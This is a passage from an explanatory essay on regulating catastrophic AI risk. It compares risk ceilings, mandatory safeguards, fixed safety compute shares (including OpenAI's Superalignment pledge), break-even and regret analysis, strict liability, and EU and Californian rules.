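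Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a risk ceiling might cost. The imaginary developer is much the same as in the work on computing, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a deadline that represents the lead over a rival.

1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times.
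2. If all computing goes to safety, each halving takes about three months, and the whole task takes 17.2 months.
3. Development may last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
4. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

One plan works as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. The developer spends a year using all its computing for safety. Its supply of chips quadruples in the meantime, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5% of its computing instead of 50%, and give the rest to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if the regulator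 could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the smallest loss to customers under a plan of this kind would be only 4.1%.

The ceiling alone does not keep the risk as low as 8%. If the three companies used their full allowance every month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated risk is lower because the danger reaches the ceiling only at the end. The total risk allowed also depends on the number of companies. A group convened by AIGI (2025) pointed out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, so a monthly limit of 1% each allows about 3% from three companies and almost 10% from ten.

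Gan also assumes that the regulator can measure the risk, which is the weakest part of the idea. Redwood Research's author expects that if assessors find a developer below a legal limit, the likely fault will be an inaccurate assessment rather than too high a limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would put pressure on assessors, and that a government could misuse the assessors' subjective judgements against a company it disliked. Koessler (2024) recommends using risk thresholds more directly if estimates of AI risk become more reliable. Waiting for better estimates seems right, because a 1% ceiling means little when two competent assessors could differ by a factor of ten.

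### Required minimum safeguards

A regulator can require specific safeguards of every organisation without estimating the total risk. Managers then can't defer them to next year's budget, and engineers no longer have to prove that each one is worth its price. Competitors have to pay for them too, so a careful company loses less business by adopting them.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four such safeguards for developers whose AI agents do much of their AI development. One is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested. This would be valuable, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether a company had complied.

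The AI Futures Project suggests a more concrete rule, under which developers could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model's age is easy to check, although auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. In Gan's model, however, a version of this rule with a longer delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. It slows development most near the end, so people spend more months exposed to the most dangerous AI models.

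A uniform list also makes some organisations buy safeguards that do little for them. British Rail's full train protection might have been worth its cost on the line out of Paddington, but a national requirement would have covered quiet branch lines as well. A regulator could let organisations substitute another safeguard if they can show that it works at least as well.

### A fixed share for safety

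Organisations could also reserve a fixed share of money or computing for safety, without having to estimate a probability or price a life. This also protects research that will make later models safer, which can otherwise be put off every year for more urgent work. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

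In an example from the AI Futures Project, 70% of computing goes to customers and 25% to safety, leaving 5% for building more capable models. The project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, to stop them from relabelling capability research as safety. A company that cheated would pay for research that also benefited its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing a company's best methods for fear of revealing them.

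OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team as its main research effort on the problem, and disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, mostly on its oldest chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

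Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The share also applied only to computing secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled in a year, 5% of the old amount would be 2.5% of the new one, not far above what the team reportedly got. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted their computing toward the 20%.

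The vague wording doesn't excuse OpenAI, however. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained, the chief technology officer reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". A better promise would have specified how many chips the team would get each quarter and named an outsider to check that it got them.

Even if a company honours a fixed share, that doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. Gan explains that a fixed share determines when new models arrive and lets the risk vary, while a ceiling limits the risk and lets the delay vary. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, staying under the ceiling would mean delaying 25 months instead of 12, and a government with a rival one year behind would probably raise the ceiling rather than wait that long.

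Gan also compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, readjusting each rule every time.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause in capability research, with its computing moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |
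| Only older models may do AI research | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |

A monthly ceiling can do the most good, but it can also raise total risk by keeping people just under it for many more months. Fixed shares direct computing to safety work from the start, when waiting is less dangerous. They look better here than OpenAI's experience suggests because Gan assumes the developer obeys the rule.

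### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis keeps the cost-benefit test but starts from the answer. Instead of estimating an unknown input, the analyst calculates how large it would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. The figure of 1 in 2,500 for safeguard B, with its $4m as a yearly cost, comes from a calculation of this kind:

*break-even chance = $4m ÷ $10bn = 1 in 2,500 a year*

If one expert puts the yearly chance of the accident at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 2,000, the company should buy B whichever expert is right. If their estimates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the decision depends on who is right, and it may be worth paying for a study. The analyst can also work out how large the loss must be to justify buying B. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the accident would have to do at least $40bn of harm, including harms that nobody has priced.

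Break-even analysis helps when numbers are missing because it is easier to judge whether a probability is above 1 in 2,500 than to estimate the probability itself. It also takes little work, and a manager who refuses B has to defend a specific belief about the danger. The analysis shows how much evidence a decision needs, but someone still has to supply that evidence. A measure's supporters can always say that an unmeasured benefit is probably large enough, as the NRC's staff in effect did when they recommended filters despite a $14.8m shortfall.

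### Regret and precaution

A decision-maker who cannot estimate even a rough probability can compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. Under the minimax-regret rule, the decision-maker picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. For example, the yearly chance of the $10bn loss might be either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

| Choice | Regret if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | Regret if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
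|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B | $3m | $0 | $3m |
| Don't buy B | $0 | $6m | $6m |

The rule favours buying B without anyone having to say which chance is more likely. But with two options like these, it gives the same answer as treating the highest and lowest chances as equally likely. If the highest chance were 1 in 2,000, not buying would have the smaller maximum regret, so the result depends largely on who sets the range.

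The rule works better when one option does reasonably well in every case. Gan used it to choose a fixed safety share before knowing how safety research works. Gan found that committing early had little downside in the cases tested, unless safety research also made models more capable.

Precautionary rules give more weight to the worst outcome. Strong versions bar anyone from going ahead with an activity until they can show that it is safe. This reverses the burden of proof that stops many safeguards, and prevents a company from treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

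The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Closing nuclear plants, for example, may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Similarly, in Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, the fixed shares that slow development raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because people live longer with models that are already dangerous.

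Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators may concentrate on preventing the worst outcome when it is extreme and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, but they must also consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates other grave risks. These conditions are necessary because someone who only minimised the worst possible loss would pay up to $10bn for B, however unlikely the accident.

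This version is convincing for a safeguard such as sealing a basement at Fukushima, which would have cost little compared with the possible loss and created no comparable danger. It is less useful for deciding whether one AI developer should pause for a long time. If Anthropic is right that careless rivals would take over, both pausing and continuing could lead to catastrophe, and the decision again depends on which is more likely to do so.

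### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company but changes how much it stands to lose. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a precaution was cheap enough to require, as it would under the Hand formula. This addresses the gap between the company's loss and society's, as long as the company can pay.

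Compulsory insurance can help when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $500m in assets can lose no more than that, so it gains only $500,000 from a safeguard that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10bn loss. If the law made it insure the full $10bn, the safeguard would cut its fair premium by about $10m, and the owners would gladly spend $4m on it. The insurer could also require safeguards before offering cover. But insurers need some idea of the probability and enough money to pay all claims at once, and for an AI catastrophe they might have neither.

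Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed strict liability for AI developers, with punitive damages for harms too large to insure. Since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe on that scale, courts would award them after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse:

*punitive damages = expected loss the developer could never pay ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit*

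Suppose a developer worth $1tn releases a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100tn of harm. The expected loss is $10bn, but the developer can pay at most $1tn, so its expected liability is only $100m, which is $9.9bn too low. If the model also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, the damages after that accident should be $99bn, to make up the difference. Before any accident happens, the developer's expected liability then equals the full $10bn, and it has a reason to spend up to that amount on prevention.

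The proposal also stops working when a smaller accident is too unlikely. If the chance of one is 1 in 100, the formula sets damages at $990bn, almost everything the developer owns, and if it is 1 in 1,000, no company could pay them. The rule would not cover a danger that causes no smaller accident first. The court would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can agree on in advance. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an award on this scale would probably need new legislation.

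Courts would also need good records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers could increase safety and reduce costs by documenting how they manage risk. However, Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies more for having analysed the risk, which suggests that such records could count against a company. Strict liability might reduce this problem, because victims could get compensation without proving that the company had weighed the risk badly, but Weil's punitive damages could bring it back.

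### How European and Californian law treat cost

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. Developers who sign the safety chapter commit to stating in advance which risks they consider acceptable and using this to decide whether to proceed. A summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that signatories must leave a margin for gaps in their tests and for people getting around the safeguards.

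The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) uses proportionality to mean that effort should match the danger. A developer has to use state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones can conclusively rule out the risk. Under the British test of gross disproportion, by contrast, an organisation can refuse a safeguard if its cost is excessive. DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft* reports that an early draft judged proportionality by whether a measure was suitable and necessary. Cost can matter under such a test when two safeguards work equally well, because the more expensive one isn't necessary.

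Cost can still influence the decision earlier, when each developer writes its own definition of acceptable risk. A company that finds strict safeguards too expensive could choose a lenient definition and then follow it faithfully. Regulators can challenge the choice, but they have no agreed standard to apply. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

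California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to the developer's judgement. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the law sets no maximum risk and no test for weighing cost. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had already published such policies, so the main change is that these commitments are now legally binding. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, a quarter of the price of safeguard B. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027.

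### Which rules have a record

Required safeguards have the clearest results. After Britain fitted a compulsory train protection system that was cheaper than full protection, it went more than eight years without a fatal crash of the kind that full protection would prevent. If such crashes had continued at two every five years, a gap that long would have had only about a 4% chance. Other improvements may have contributed.

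The FAA's limit shows how a ceiling can fail. After the first 737 MAX crash, the agency's forecast worked out to one crash every 28 million flight hours, assuming each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year. That is about 35 times the one-in-a-billion limit, yet the aircraft stayed in service. The low limit may have made other aircraft safer, but it couldn't correct a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond.

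Strict, unlimited liability was not enough to get TEPCO to seal a basement at Fukushima. Japanese law made the company liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault and without any cap, but required financial cover of only ¥120bn, less than 1% of the ¥13.3tn a court later found the company had lost. TEPCO needed government money to compensate the victims. However, one disaster can't show how many others the law prevented.

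OpenAI's fixed share is the only one of these rules with a measured result for AI, and the measurement covers how much computing the team received, not how much safer anyone became. Estimates of how risk ceilings and minimum shares affect AI risk come from simulations. The American budget office has recommended break-even analysis to agencies since 2003, but this affects how officials justify a rule more than what a company must do. Enforcement of the European rules was due to begin four months ago, and California's law is less than a year old.
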